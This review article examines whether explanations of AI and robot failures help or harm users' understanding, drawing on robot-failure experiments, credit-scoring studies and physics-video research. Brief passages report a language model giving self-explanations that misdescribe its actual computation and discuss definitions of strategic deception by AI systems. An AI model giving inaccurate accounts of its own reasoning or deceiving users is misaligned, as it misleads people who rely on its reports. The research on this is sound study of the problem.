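# Can a System's Explanation Confuse Its Users? Measuring Whether Explanations Help or Harm Understanding of AI Failures

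## What is an explanation of a failure, and what does it mean to understand one?

Explainable AI is the field of research on making the behaviour of artificial intelligence systems understandable to people. Engineers no longer write most of these systems rule by rule. A neural network learns from examples, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings. Even its builders can learn little from those settings about why it produced a particular output. Researchers have therefore developed ways to attach an explanation to the output, such as a sentence naming a reason, a coloured overlay on a picture, or a written chain of steps. In this broad sense, an explanation is anything a system presents to account for its behaviour.

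A system fails when it gives a wrong output or leaves a task undone, judged against a known right answer or goal. People want explanations most when this happens, but the evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier user studies and finds that some kinds of explanation improved people's predictions of what a system would do, while others made no difference or were associated with worse predictions.

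### A robot, a remote control and a book

A robot's failure to turn on a TV can illustrate most of the ideas in this section. For an experiment on mismatched explanations, Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues (2024) filmed a Pepper robot in a mock living room, as described in *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures*. The robot's plan is to drive to a table, pick up the remote control, drive to the TV and point the remote at it. A book partly covers the remote. A person standing at the table could probably still recognize the remote, but the robot does not detect it, and the TV stays off.

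The robot then explains itself in three ways at once. It says aloud that it failed because it "could not find a remote control on the table". An image from its camera has labels on the table and closed book it recognised, but not on the remote. A list beside the image shows the steps in its plan so far, each with the condition it depended on. The robot needed to know where the table was to drive there, and it needed to detect a remote on the table to pick it up. The list marks the pickup as the step that failed.

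Limited sensing is only one way a robot can fail. In the same experiment, a chair blocks the robot's way to a light switch, and in another task the robot looks for a plate in the rack when the plate is in the sink. All three failures look much alike from across the room because the robot stops without finishing the job.

### Where explanations come from

The robot's spoken sentence is a stated cause. The simplest way to produce one is to script it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, drew up a tree of the ways a simulated robot could fail to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and wrote explanations to match each cause. They then trained a small neural network to generate such sentences word by word from the robot's state, which included its speed, its distance from the object, and which actions had finished or returned an error.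 Pramanick and Rossi (2024), in *Multimodal Coherent Explanation Generation of Robot Failures*, instead used a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. They turned the robot's plan and its observation after each action into a plain-language log, put the log into a template, and used the model to write the cause and the moment of the failure.

A heat map gives each part of the input, such as a pixel, word or moment in a recording, a score for how much it mattered to the output, and shows that score as a colour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute the scores. The most direct is to delete or mask one piece of the input and measure how much the output changes. If f(x) is the system's score for the output it gave, the importance of piece i is roughly f(x) minus f(x without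 i). Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each piece, fit a simple model that imitates the system around one input, or average each piece's contribution over many combinations of the other pieces. A heat map over the robot's camera image could show which pixels led its vision software to report a book.

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before its answer. The model writes both one word at a time, and each word depends on the text before it, so the trace can shape the answer. But the trace may not describe how the model reached that answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal computation of its model Claude as it solved problems. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate step from the trace in the internal computation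 too. But when Claude had to give the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation for which they could find no evidence.

An account written after the event starts from a finished output. The account may come from a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, or from the model itself when a person asks why it answered as it did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) points out that the separate generator's account is not guaranteed to match what the system did. These forms overlap, since the Pepper robot's sentence states a cause and also comes after the event. It matters whether any such account is based on a log of what the system did or only on a general sense of how explanations usually sound.

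### Correctness and plausibility

The correctness of an explanation, which many papers call faithfulness or fidelity, is how closely it matches what produced the behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the system was right or the explanation is faithful.

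Pramanick and Rossi give an example of a plausible but incorrect explanation, involving another robot that fails to turn on a television. According to the language model's text, the robot failed because it could not locate the remote control. In fact, the robot had located the remote under a book, but the book was blocking it. Almost the same sentence is correct about the Pepper robot. Because it is equally believable in both cases, a listener could not tell which one it correctly explains without the robots' records.

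An explanation can be correct without being plausible. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the total and one that computes the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead describes the method children learn at school, including carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible but incorrect as a description of this computation. Few people would accept the correct, two-path description as a sensible way to add two numbers, and some might take it as a sign that the system cannot add.

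As Baer and colleagues note, an explanation can be right about the model and still be wrong about the task. For example, one image classifier learned to identify horses from a copyright tag that appeared on horse pictures. A correct explanation of its output would cite the tag, even though the tag is a bad reason to call something a horse. Correct explanations of failures will often cite bad reasons because the system often used them, and an invented good reason can easily sound better. Where an explanation has legal consequences, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful one "may be the worst-case scenario".

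Neither property determines whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, which Sun treats as a separate quality called utility. When the goal is to understand a failure, utility depends on what counts as understanding it.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for self-explaining systems, acknowledges that researchers have no uniform definition of understanding. It borrows a practical one from Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), who describe understanding in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* through what a person is able to do. Their reasons include that disciplines from philosophy to educational psychology already tie understanding to abilities, and that abilities are easier to test than mental representations. They list six groups of abilities: recognizing, assessing,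 predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Designing a system is a job for engineers, and recognizing, which here means being able to read the image or the list at all, is a precondition for the rest. The remaining four can be turned into questions for a person in the living room.

| Ability | Term in Speith and colleagues | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something went wrong | Assessing | Did the robot do what it should have done? | No, it stopped at the table and the TV is still off |
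| Naming the cause | Explaining | Why did it fail? | It did not detect the remote, because a book covered part of it |
| Choosing a remedy | Intervening | What would you do now? | Move the book |
| Predicting the next failure | Predicting | When will this happen again? | When something partly covers the object the robot needs |

Noticing a failure counts as part of understanding it, because people can miss one. When Pramanick and colleagues asked participants about the videos before giving them any explanation, 87% recognised that the robot had not completed its task, but only 52% thought something had gone wrong.

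A person can know the cause of a failure without knowing how to fix it, because a true explanation of the cause can be too vague to act on. In the system that Das and colleagues built, the same detection error occurs when an object is hidden behind something and when it is absent. They compared explanations such as "Robot could not find the object" with longer ones that also said the object was hidden from view. A person in the living room who hears only the short version can repeat it correctly and then search the kitchen for a remote that is on the living room table. Das and colleagues therefore scored people's answers about the cause and the solution separately. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) similarly distinguishes comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how".

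Someone who clears the table out of habit has fixed the problem without knowing what it was. Someone else in the household may notice that the robot fails on evenings when somebody has been reading on the sofa, and so predict the next failure fairly well without knowing why it happens. A person who names the cause and moves the book may conclude that the robot has trouble with books, and be surprised the following week when a newspaper causes the same failure.

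Baer and colleagues found this kind of split in an experiment. Participants saw curves overlaid with heat maps and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each curve, a task known as forward simulation. In the group that saw fully correct heat maps, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right. When asked afterwards what pattern the AI used, only 12 of those 23 named the right one, while nine named a wrong one and two reported none. The researchers note that part of this gap may come from the difficulty of putting an abstract shape into words, but a study that measured only prediction would have missed the gap.

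Tests like these measure people's objective understanding. Subjective understanding is how well people say they understand, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the best-known scales, which measures explanation satisfaction, the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Even the person searching the kitchen for the remote might give the robot's explanation the highest rating on this scale.

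### The hope behind explainable AI, and why failures test it hardest

Hoffman and colleagues also state the hope behind the field as a hypothesis: good, satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model of the system, meaning a working picture of how it behaves, and this model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They expect users to bring questions to an explanation such as "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?", which are close to choosing a remedy and predicting the next failure.

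Roboticists expect much the same. In *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues reason that a person who understands a robot better can anticipate its actions and adapt to them. They acknowledge that performance might also drop, since an explanation is one more thing to process. They add that a good explanation should sometimes lower trust, for instance when it shows that a robot made the right decision for the wrong reasons.

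Failures test this chain more than successes do. A person who accepts a correct output is right even if the explanation was poor. But accepting a wrong output is a mistake, so an explanation that merely makes people more comfortable with the system's outputs in general will do harm.

The explanation also comes from the system that has just failed. The Pepper robot has no record of a half-covered remote because it failed to detect the remote. Its explanation can therefore be correct about the robot and still leave out the book covering the remote, which is the one fact the person needs. The person can work this out by comparing the labelled image with the actual table, but has to think of doing so. Das and colleagues could include "hidden from view" in their scripted explanations because they had staged the failures and knew the causes.

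Das and colleagues expect homeowners, laboratory technicians and warehouse workers to be first on the scene when a robot stops. These people lack the training to check the explanation they receive. Many hardware and software faults leave no visible sign, so the explanation may be their only information about what went wrong.

Explanations written by language models may describe how a person would do a task rather than how the model did it. Anthropic suggests that Claude describes carrying the 1 when it explains addition because it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people. If that is right, such explanations should be least reliable where a machine works least like a person, and many failures occur in those cases. For example, a system may register a book on a table but miss the remote control sticking out from under it, a mistake few people would make.

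## When does an explanation count as confusing?

People call an explanation confusing for two reasons. They may feel unable to make sense of it, or it may leave them with a less accurate belief about the failure than they would have had without it, for example by replacing a right idea of the cause with a wrong one. These problems often occur together, but not always.

Suppose that four people have watched the Pepper robot stop at the table without turning on the TV. All four know that someone left a book on the table, and they suspect that it is to blame. They then hear the robot's explanation that it could not find a remote control on the table, which is correct. They might react like this:

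| | Belief about the cause is no worse | Belief about the cause is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Feels clear | Anna sees that the robot's camera image has no label on the remote, and concludes that the book hid it | Ben is on the sofa and cannot see the tabletop. He drops the idea about the book and is sure that someone took the remote away |
| Feels stuck | Carla can see the remote sticking out from under the book. She cannot understand how the robot missed it, but still suspects the book | Dev can see the remote too. He wonders whether the robot went to the wrong table or has a broken camera, and stops thinking about the book |

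Carla and Dev know they have a problem, so they will probably look again or ask someone. Ben will search the other rooms. If a researcher gives all four a questionnaire about whether the explanation was clear and sufficient, Ben will answer much as Anna does. The researcher can find out that Ben is wrong only by asking him what caused the failure.

Asking Ben how sure he is may not help either. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) had 200 people judge statements about four common kinds of explanation. Some statements concerned information the explanation did not contain. People who wrongly read that information into the explanation were more confident than people who recognised it was missing.

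### Feeling stuck

Much of the research on felt confusion comes from the study of learning, where researchers trace it to a mismatch between new information and what a person already knows. In *Detecting Interlocutor Confusion in Situated Human-Avatar Dialogue*, Li, Kelleher and Ross (2022) define confusion for conversations with machines as a mental state in which "a human experiences obstacles in the flow of interaction". The person may react with words, sounds or facial expressions, and will typically want to resolve the confusion within a reasonable time. If it lasts longer, they may become frustrated or leave the conversation.

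Li and colleagues also take four triggers of confusion from earlier research. All of them can occur when a robot explains a failure:

- Complex information is hard for a particular person to take in, though someone else might manage it easily. A robot that read out its whole sensor log would confuse most people at home, but an engineer might want exactly that.
- Contradictory information cannot all be true. The robot might say that it cannot find the TV while its camera image shows a labelled TV.
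- Insufficient information leaves out something that the person needs, as when the robot reports only that it failed.
- Inconsistent feedback does not fit the interaction so far. A person might put the remote in full view at the robot's request, only to hear the same request again.

Li and colleagues tried to confuse 19 people with complex information, insufficient information and negative reactions to correct answers. The participants solved short problems with an animated character that a researcher controlled. In one confusing problem, the character asked how many of the 66 people in a playground were teachers, but gave only the number of girls. On a five-point scale, participants rated their confusion at 3.50 on average for the confusing versions and 2.97 for the plain ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Only the maths problems showed a clear difference.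 Li and colleagues conclude that people are not always aware of their confusion, partly because software that analysed the participants' faces did find differences. But the other problems may not have been very confusing, or the study may have been too small to detect the effect.

*Adapting Robot's Explanation for Failures Based on Observed Human Behavior* (Naoum, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definition to robot failures and treats insufficient information as especially important. The robot in the study's data sometimes said only that it couldn't pick up an object and that the person should hand it over. In a longer version, it added that the object didn't fit in its gripper. Someone who hears only the short version knows what to do this time but not which objects the robot will be unable to pick up later.

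Nothing in this definition concerns whether the person's belief is true. By its standard, Ben isn't confused at all.

### Harm to whom, and on what question?

The explanation harmed Ben because it led him to give up a correct suspicion. If he had first blamed a flat battery in the robot, the same explanation would have replaced one wrong cause with another, but he would at least have learned that the problem involved the remote. So whether an explanation does harm depends on what the person would have believed without it.

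Whether an explanation is harmful also depends on the question the person wants to answer. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A lending model may use facts that predict repayment without causing it. A correct account of the model's decision could therefore give an applicant the wrong idea of how to become a safer borrower.

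Different people can also need different explanations of the same decision. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected applicant without technical training who receives a SHAP explanation, which scores how much each input raised or lowered the result. They classify this explanation as incoherent for that applicant, although data scientists routinely use such scores. In their view, an explanation's quality depends on the recipient, the goal and the circumstances, which is why researchers find it so hard to define a good one.

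This account of harm is still useful, even though no manufacturer can test an explanation on every owner and every question. A manufacturer can test the explanation on a sample of likely owners, using a few important questions. It might find, for example, that the explanation makes home users worse at naming the cause of a failure. That claim is narrower than "this explanation is confusing", and an experiment could show it to be false.

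By this standard, a correct explanation can do harm, as one did to Ben. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) also describes a person who sees a correct chart of what counted for and against them in an AI's prediction, and wrongly infers that increasing something that counted against them would improve the outcome. The paper calls such explanations "leaky" because people can't interpret them correctly without knowing details that the explanations hide. Harm in this sense doesn't depend on whether the explanation is to blame for the person's conclusion. If people do worse after receiving a correct explanation, its designers have a reason to change it.

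An incorrect explanation can also help people choose the right remedy while harming their understanding of the cause and their ability to predict the next failure. The robot described by Pramanick and Rossi had located the remote under a book, but said in its explanation that it had not. A person who believed the explanation would probably uncover the remote, as they should, but would be wrong about the cause. They might also wrongly expect the robot to succeed if the remote were in a closed glass cabinet, because the robot could see it there.

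Felt confusion can be useful too. *Automatically Detecting Confusion and Conflict During Collaborative Learning*, a 2024 paper on students who work together, reviews evidence that confusion can motivate learners to resolve the mismatch and so understand the problem more deeply. If they can't resolve it, they may become frustrated and then bored. Li and colleagues describe a model with two thresholds. Confusion between the thresholds is productive because learners are working to overcome it, while confusion above the upper one tends to turn into frustration.

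Carla's confusion could be productive. She can see the remote, so the robot's sentence makes sense only if the robot cannot recognise something that she can. If she then looks at the camera image and finds no label on the remote, she will learn something about the robot's vision that will help when a newspaper causes the same problem. A researcher who tested her before she checked the image would miss this. But she can work this out only because she can see both the table and the image. If the cause were a software fault with no visible sign, she might stay confused. A warehouse worker with a stopped robot in the aisle may also lack the time that students have set aside for learning.

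*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that an explanation that contradicts what an expert knows may lead them to doubt a correct prediction, but may also help them find a fault in the system. Users also tend to be confused when two explanation methods disagree about the same classifier, and may lose trust in the system. Yet some auditors have used such disagreements as evidence that the classifier itself is not robust.

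### Incorrect, incomplete, misleading and deceptive explanations

An explanation is incorrect if it doesn't match what the system did. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that cites employment stability when the model doesn't use it. An engineer could discover this by inspecting the model, without asking applicants how they understood the explanation.

All explanations leave something out, but an explanation is incomplete if it leaves out something the person needs to answer their question. The Pepper robot's sentence is complete enough for someone who only wants to know where the plan broke down, but incomplete for someone who wants to know what to move.

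Xuan and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers use "misleading" in several ways, and themselves applied it to correct explanations that people easily over-interpret. They contrasted these with Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations, which deliberately misrepresented a model to hide its unfairness, and with the "placebic" explanations studied by Eiband and colleagues, which contain no useful information. Bove and colleagues call an explanation misleading when the system's prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful to the model. Taken literally, this definition would make every explanation of a classifier's mistake misleading, even one that helped people spot the mistake.

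For AI failures, the everyday meaning of "misleading" is more useful. An explanation misleads someone if it causes them to believe something false. Researchers have to test what people believe to find out whether this happened, because an incorrect explanation doesn't mislead anyone if nobody believes it.

Deception usually involves a purpose as well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a 2025 paper on the study of AI models' internal workings, describes deception as causing a false belief in someone else with an intention or goal in doing so. On this view, misleading someone by accident isn't deception, so the robot's explanation, which was correct but incomplete for Ben's purposes, misled him without deceiving him.

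*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses "deception" more broadly, for AI behaviour ranging from "behavioral" to "strategic" deception. Calling deception strategic requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and that it selects its output on this basis. A system could produce the same false explanation by mistake or strategically, so researchers could not tell which from the words alone. They would need other evidence, such as how the system behaves when its incentives change.

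People can also use a system's explanations to deceive. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman she would have got a loan if she had a higher income, had been in her job longer and had asked for a smaller loan. Everything the lender tells her is correct, but it deliberately leaves out that the system would have approved her if she were a man.

### An experiment on contradictory explanations

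Contradictory information is a particular risk for a robot that explains itself in several forms at once. Most existing methods generate each form separately, and a language model may invent details that don't match the robot's camera image. Pramanick and colleagues therefore wrote three versions of the Pepper robot's explanations for each failure.

In the coherent version of the TV example, the speech, the image and the list of steps are all consistent with the robot failing to detect the remote. In the contradictory version, the robot says it could not find the TV to point the remote at, but the image shows a box around a detected TV. In the version that Pramanick and colleagues call dissociated, the robot says it could not find a remote on the table, but the image shows the TV, which neither supports nor contradicts the sentence. This can happen when a robot detects a failure some time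 after its cause and shows what it saw at the time of detection. The researchers expected people to see dissociated explanations as incomplete and contradictory ones as incorrect.

They also define the three conditions in logic. They treat each form of explanation as a set of statements joined by "and", and compare the forms in pairs:

- Contradiction (C1): a statement in one form logically contradicts a statement in the other.
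- Coherence (C3): a statement in one form entails a statement in the other, meaning that if it is true, the other must be true as well. In addition, C1 must be false.
- Dissociation (C2): not (C1 and C3).

The formula for dissociation, "not (C1 and C3)", contains a mistake. C3 requires C1 to be false, so the two can never hold together, and the formula is true of every explanation, including the coherent and contradictory ones. Pramanick and colleagues describe dissociation in their text as the absence of both entailing and contradictory statements, so they must mean "neither C1 nor C3". The paper by Pramanick and Rossi contains the same mistake. The mistake probably didn't affect the experiment, because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand.

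Coherence in this sense does not guarantee correctness. If a robot mistakes a phone for the remote, its speech, image and plan could all agree and all be wrong. With no contradiction to notice, the listener could easily end up as confident and as wrong as Ben.

The experiment had 74 participants, after attention checks excluded another 28. Their average age was 28, and 45% had no previous experience with robots. Each person saw the robot fail at all three tasks, which involved the light switch, the TV and the plate. They received a different version of the explanation for each task, with versions and tasks paired at random.

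For each task, participants watched a video of the failure and said whether the robot had completed the task and whether something had gone wrong. They then watched the explanation and answered three questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe". They could give their reasons in writing, and they ranked the speech, image and text by helpfulness.

Pramanick and colleagues used chi-square tests to check whether the answers varied with the version of the explanation. A larger chi-square value means the answers differed more from what would be expected if the version made no difference. Cramér's V measures the strength of the association from 0 to 1.

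| Question after the explanation | Chi-square | p | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did something go wrong? | 4.62 | .329 | Not given |
| Was the information sufficient to understand what happened? | 34.14 | < .001 | 0.28 |
| Was it a correct description of what happened? | 30.75 | < .001 | 0.27 |

Coherence was associated with whether people judged the explanation sufficient and correct, but not detectably with whether they recognised that something had gone wrong. Those judgements are opinions about the explanation and don't show whether people had found the cause of the failure. Ben, for example, would have said the information was sufficient.

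A low rating for correctness could even be a good sign. In the TV task, the robot failed because it did not detect the remote, but the contradictory explanation also names a false cause, so participants who called it incorrect were right. At least for this task, the contradictory and coherent versions therefore differed in correctness as well as coherence, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two.

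Asking whether something went wrong is closer to a test of understanding, because the question has a right answer. Participants answered it before and after the explanation, so the researchers could check whether it made them better or worse at noticing the failure. Pramanick and colleagues planned to make this comparison in a fuller analysis and to study the written reasons, which might show what people thought the cause was. They do not appear to have published that analysis as of December 2026.

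The reported p-values may also make the results look more certain than they are. A chi-square test assumes that every answer is independent, but answers from the same person usually aren't. The 74 participants gave 213 sets of answers, and the reported values of Cramér's V fit a calculation that counts all 213.

The result for correctness has a more serious problem. The paper gives a residual for each combination of answer and version, which measures how far the number of such answers was from the expected number. The largest is 1.88, for people who answered "no" after a contradictory explanation, and Pramanick and colleagues infer that contradiction contributed most to the association. But the squares of these residuals should add up to at least the chi-square value of 30.75, and they add up to only about 6.7. A chi-square of 6.7 would not be statistically significant in this test. Some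 of these figures must be wrong, so the result needs rechecking against the data. The paper gives no residuals for sufficiency, so that result cannot be checked this way.

### Detecting and repairing contradictions

Pramanick and Rossi developed a method to catch incoherent explanations before a person receives them. It compares a written explanation with a graphic showing a robot's plan and observations. A classifier takes the graphic's contents as a series of statements and predicts whether they support the text, contradict it or do neither.

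The classifier started as a language model that had already learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using about 764,000 pairs of sentences. It was then trained on robot failures from a simulated household. An existing collection supplied 260 examples, 29 of which contained a contradiction, although the collection was not designed to study coherence and included explanations by human experts. Automatically altering plans and observations produced another 1,240 examples.

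The classifier scored 0.87 on the test set, where 1 is perfect and the three categories count equally. A similar model without the earlier training on sentence pairs scored 0.67. But on household tasks absent from its training, such as making a salad, the classifier's score fell to 0.59. Its score for contradictions alone was 0.52, so in a new home it would probably miss some contradictions or raise false alarms.

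The repair depends on the type of incoherence. If the graphic neither supports nor contradicts the text, the method treats the text as correct and searches for another moment in the robot's record that supports it. If the two contradict each other, the method treats the text as wrong and replaces it with a simpler sentence, which states only that the robot failed at the task because it could not perform a particular action at a particular time.

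This removes the contradiction, but the explanation no longer states the cause. It replaces one trigger on Li and colleagues' list, contradictory information, with another, insufficient information. Pramanick and Rossi acknowledge that the new sentence is less specific, but prefer it to a contradictory explanation.

Assuming that the graphic is right can also make an explanation worse when the robot's perception caused the failure. Suppose the Pepper robot's text had correctly stated that the remote was on the table under a book. The robot hadn't detected the remote, so the method might treat the text as contradicting the graphic and delete the fact that Ben needed. Pramanick and Rossi tested the classifier on labelled examples and left user studies for later, so their results don't show whether the repair helps people understand failures better.

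## Why can an explanation leave a person understanding less?

The robot's sentence about the remote control was true, but Ben read too much into it and gave up his correct suspicion about the book. This is one of six ways an explanation can leave someone with a worse belief. The explanation may also be false. It may contain so much detail that people miss the important part, or so little that they have to guess. It may reassure them so much that they stop checking, or lead them to look for a general rule and overlook the exceptions.

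These mechanisms can combine, and researchers have seldom tested them separately on AI failures. Some of the best evidence comes from studies of physics lessons, credit scores and imaginary vehicles.

### Believing a false explanation

Suppose the Pepper robot had said that the TV was unplugged. Its owner doesn't know what the robot detected but knows that plugs come loose, so the explanation seems reasonable. The owner accepts it, stops thinking about the book and looks behind the TV. One look at the plug would correct this mistake, but a false claim about a software fault would be harder to check.

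Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested how a false explanation affects people who know little about a subject. They randomly assigned 149 trainee primary school teachers to watch one of two short videos about force. One video taught the misconception that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out. The other correctly taught that a force makes an object accelerate, and that friction stops a rolling golf ball. Both videos had the same speaker, similar pictures and the golf ball example.

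Before and after the video, the students answered nine questions. Each had two correct answers and two that followed from the misconception.

| Average share of answers chosen | False video | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, before | 48% | 45% |
| Correct answers, after | 50% | 63% |
| Misconception answers, before | 34% | 33% |
| Misconception answers, after | 65% | 35% |

The false video almost doubled the share of misconception answers but hardly changed the share of correct answers. Students could choose both kinds of answer to the same question, so some probably added the false idea to what they already believed. The two groups were about equally convinced that their video was good, that they had understood it and that they needed no more teaching. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the false video to be more convincing, because the misconception fits everyday experience,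 but they found no significant difference.

The questions stayed close to the content of the videos, so some students may have repeated what they had just heard without believing it. Still, their mistakes matched the false content, as would be expected if the students believed it. Mistakes unrelated to a false explanation's content would more likely come from general confusion or distrust. Experiments with deliberately wrong explanations of AI outputs can test this more directly.

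### Reading too much into a true explanation

People usually come to an explanation with a question. If the explanation answers a slightly different question, they may assume a connection between the two without noticing. Their conclusion then seems to come from the explanation, and they trust it accordingly.

In their 2024 experiment, Xuan and colleagues measured how often this happens. Participants saw explanations of software that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from facts such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI). The researchers chose two simple kinds of model whose workings are fully visible, so they could be sure that every explanation was correct. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation in random order:

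- A bar chart showed how important each fact was to the model overall.
- A plot showed how one person's prediction would change with the values of two facts.
- A sentence gave the smallest change that would have led to a different prediction, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.
- A diagram or equation showed the whole model.

Participants then judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. For example, the bar chart indicated how much each factor mattered but not in which direction, so it could show that glucose was the most important factor but not whether a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the predicted risk.

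When an explanation stated the information asked about, 85% of answers were correct for the plot, compared with 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the whole model. When the information was not stated, participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% recognised that they couldn't infer the answer. On average, they chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was the right answer four times. People who did well on the stated information were not detectably better at recognising what was missing.

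Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their confidence averaged 72 for questions about stated information and 67 for questions about unstated information, so they had some sense that the latter were harder. But participants who read unstated information into an explanation were more confident than those who did not. The difference was significant for the bar chart and the whole model, but not for the plot or the counterfactual.

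Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. Their results support this only in part. The whole model was the hardest explanation to understand, yet participants read too much into it about as often as into the bar chart and the plot. Only the counterfactual misled them clearly less often, and that could be because the questions differed for each kind of explanation.

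The experiment also had no comparison group that saw no explanation. Many people already believe that a high BMI raises the risk of disease, and they may have relied on this belief when they judged the bar chart. The belief may also have been true of the model. The results therefore show that people misjudge what an explanation establishes, but not that they would have understood the model better without one. If people who had seen no explanation held the same beliefs with the same confidence, there would be little reason to think the explanation caused them.

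### Tracing and correcting the misreadings

*Explanation Navigator* looked for the assumptions behind such mistakes. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. In their example, an applicant named Alex scored 31. Participants saw three correct explanations of the score, one at a time, answered questions about it, and described how they reached their answers.

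| Explanation | What it showed | What some people also read into it | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | How much each fact about Alex raised or lowered the score | How the score would change if that fact changed | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The smallest changes that would give Alex a particular score | Which facts mattered most to the current score | 7 of 9 |
| Curves | How the score would change if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same | Which facts mattered most to the current score | 9 of 9 |

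A feature with a steep curve may not explain why Alex's score is lower than average, but it is tempting to assume that it does because the curve shows that the score is sensitive to that feature. Suppose that each extra percentage point of on-time payments adds two points to anyone's score, and that Alex's payment record is exactly average. The curve for on-time payments is steep, but Alex's payment record doesn't explain why the score is lower than average. All nine participants also assumed that Alex's curves would apply to other applicants.

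Showing people more explanations did not reliably help. Participants who saw all three explanations at once had enough information to answer every question correctly, but they tended to choose a favourite and use it to interpret the others. One person inferred the most important facts from the curves, then took similar results in the contributions chart as proof that this was a valid way to read curves. Another could not make sense of the contributions chart and ignored it.

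A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation had the same problem. It gave people the right information without telling them why their earlier inference was wrong. One participant read about the contributions and still believed that the facts in the counterfactual must be the important ones.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that identifies what the person wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it. If it can't, the chatbot explains why not, then shows an explanation that can. If someone looking at the curves asks which fact mattered most, the chatbot would explain that each curve shows the effect of varying one fact, not how much that fact contributed to the current score, and then show the contributions chart. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, but ordinary software calculates the explanations,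 and the researchers wrote the descriptions of what each one can and cannot show.

They tested this with 316 people, each of whom saw either contributions or curves for two applicants. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it. The second group also had a restricted chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and the third had the full chatbot. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was that participants could not tell from the explanation.

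| Correct answers to the six questions | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Limits and a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot worked, at least in the short term. Scores on the four questions that the explanation could answer rose by about 13 percentage points for both kinds of explanation. People had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, because that would have lowered these scores.

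But the people who used a chatbot also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, and had to ask at least five questions about each applicant. The researchers had prepared the chatbot to correct misreadings found in their interviews, and the test covered many of the same misreadings. The chatbot may do less well with mistakes that nobody anticipated. Even with its help, people got more than a third of the six questions wrong.

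Learning about the contributions chart's limits made people less satisfied with it. People who learned only what the chart could not show understood it better than people who received no such warning, but they rated it as less detailed.

### Too much detail

An explanation can contain the right cause and still fail to convey it. If the Pepper robot read out its whole sensor log, its owner would have to work out which entry mattered while keeping the others in mind. The owner might give up before the robot reached the entry about the remote control, or remember a striking but harmless detail, such as a wheel that slipped on the carpet.

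There is little evidence that more detail makes people understand less. In the 2024 experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people got half of the questions about the whole model wrong, even though the answers were on the screen. But they did almost as badly with the counterfactual, which was a short sentence about two facts. Something other than the amount of detail must have made at least one of these explanations hard to understand.

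Xuan and colleagues also describe earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who showed people the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm. People did better on tests of their understanding but didn't feel they understood the algorithm any better, possibly because they felt overloaded by the detail.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues found a different drawback to explanations in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. They placed people in a simulated office on a computer, where a robot led them to a meeting room by an obviously roundabout route to show that it could make mistakes. An emergency then began, and a crowd ran towards one exit while the robot pointed to another that was equally far away.

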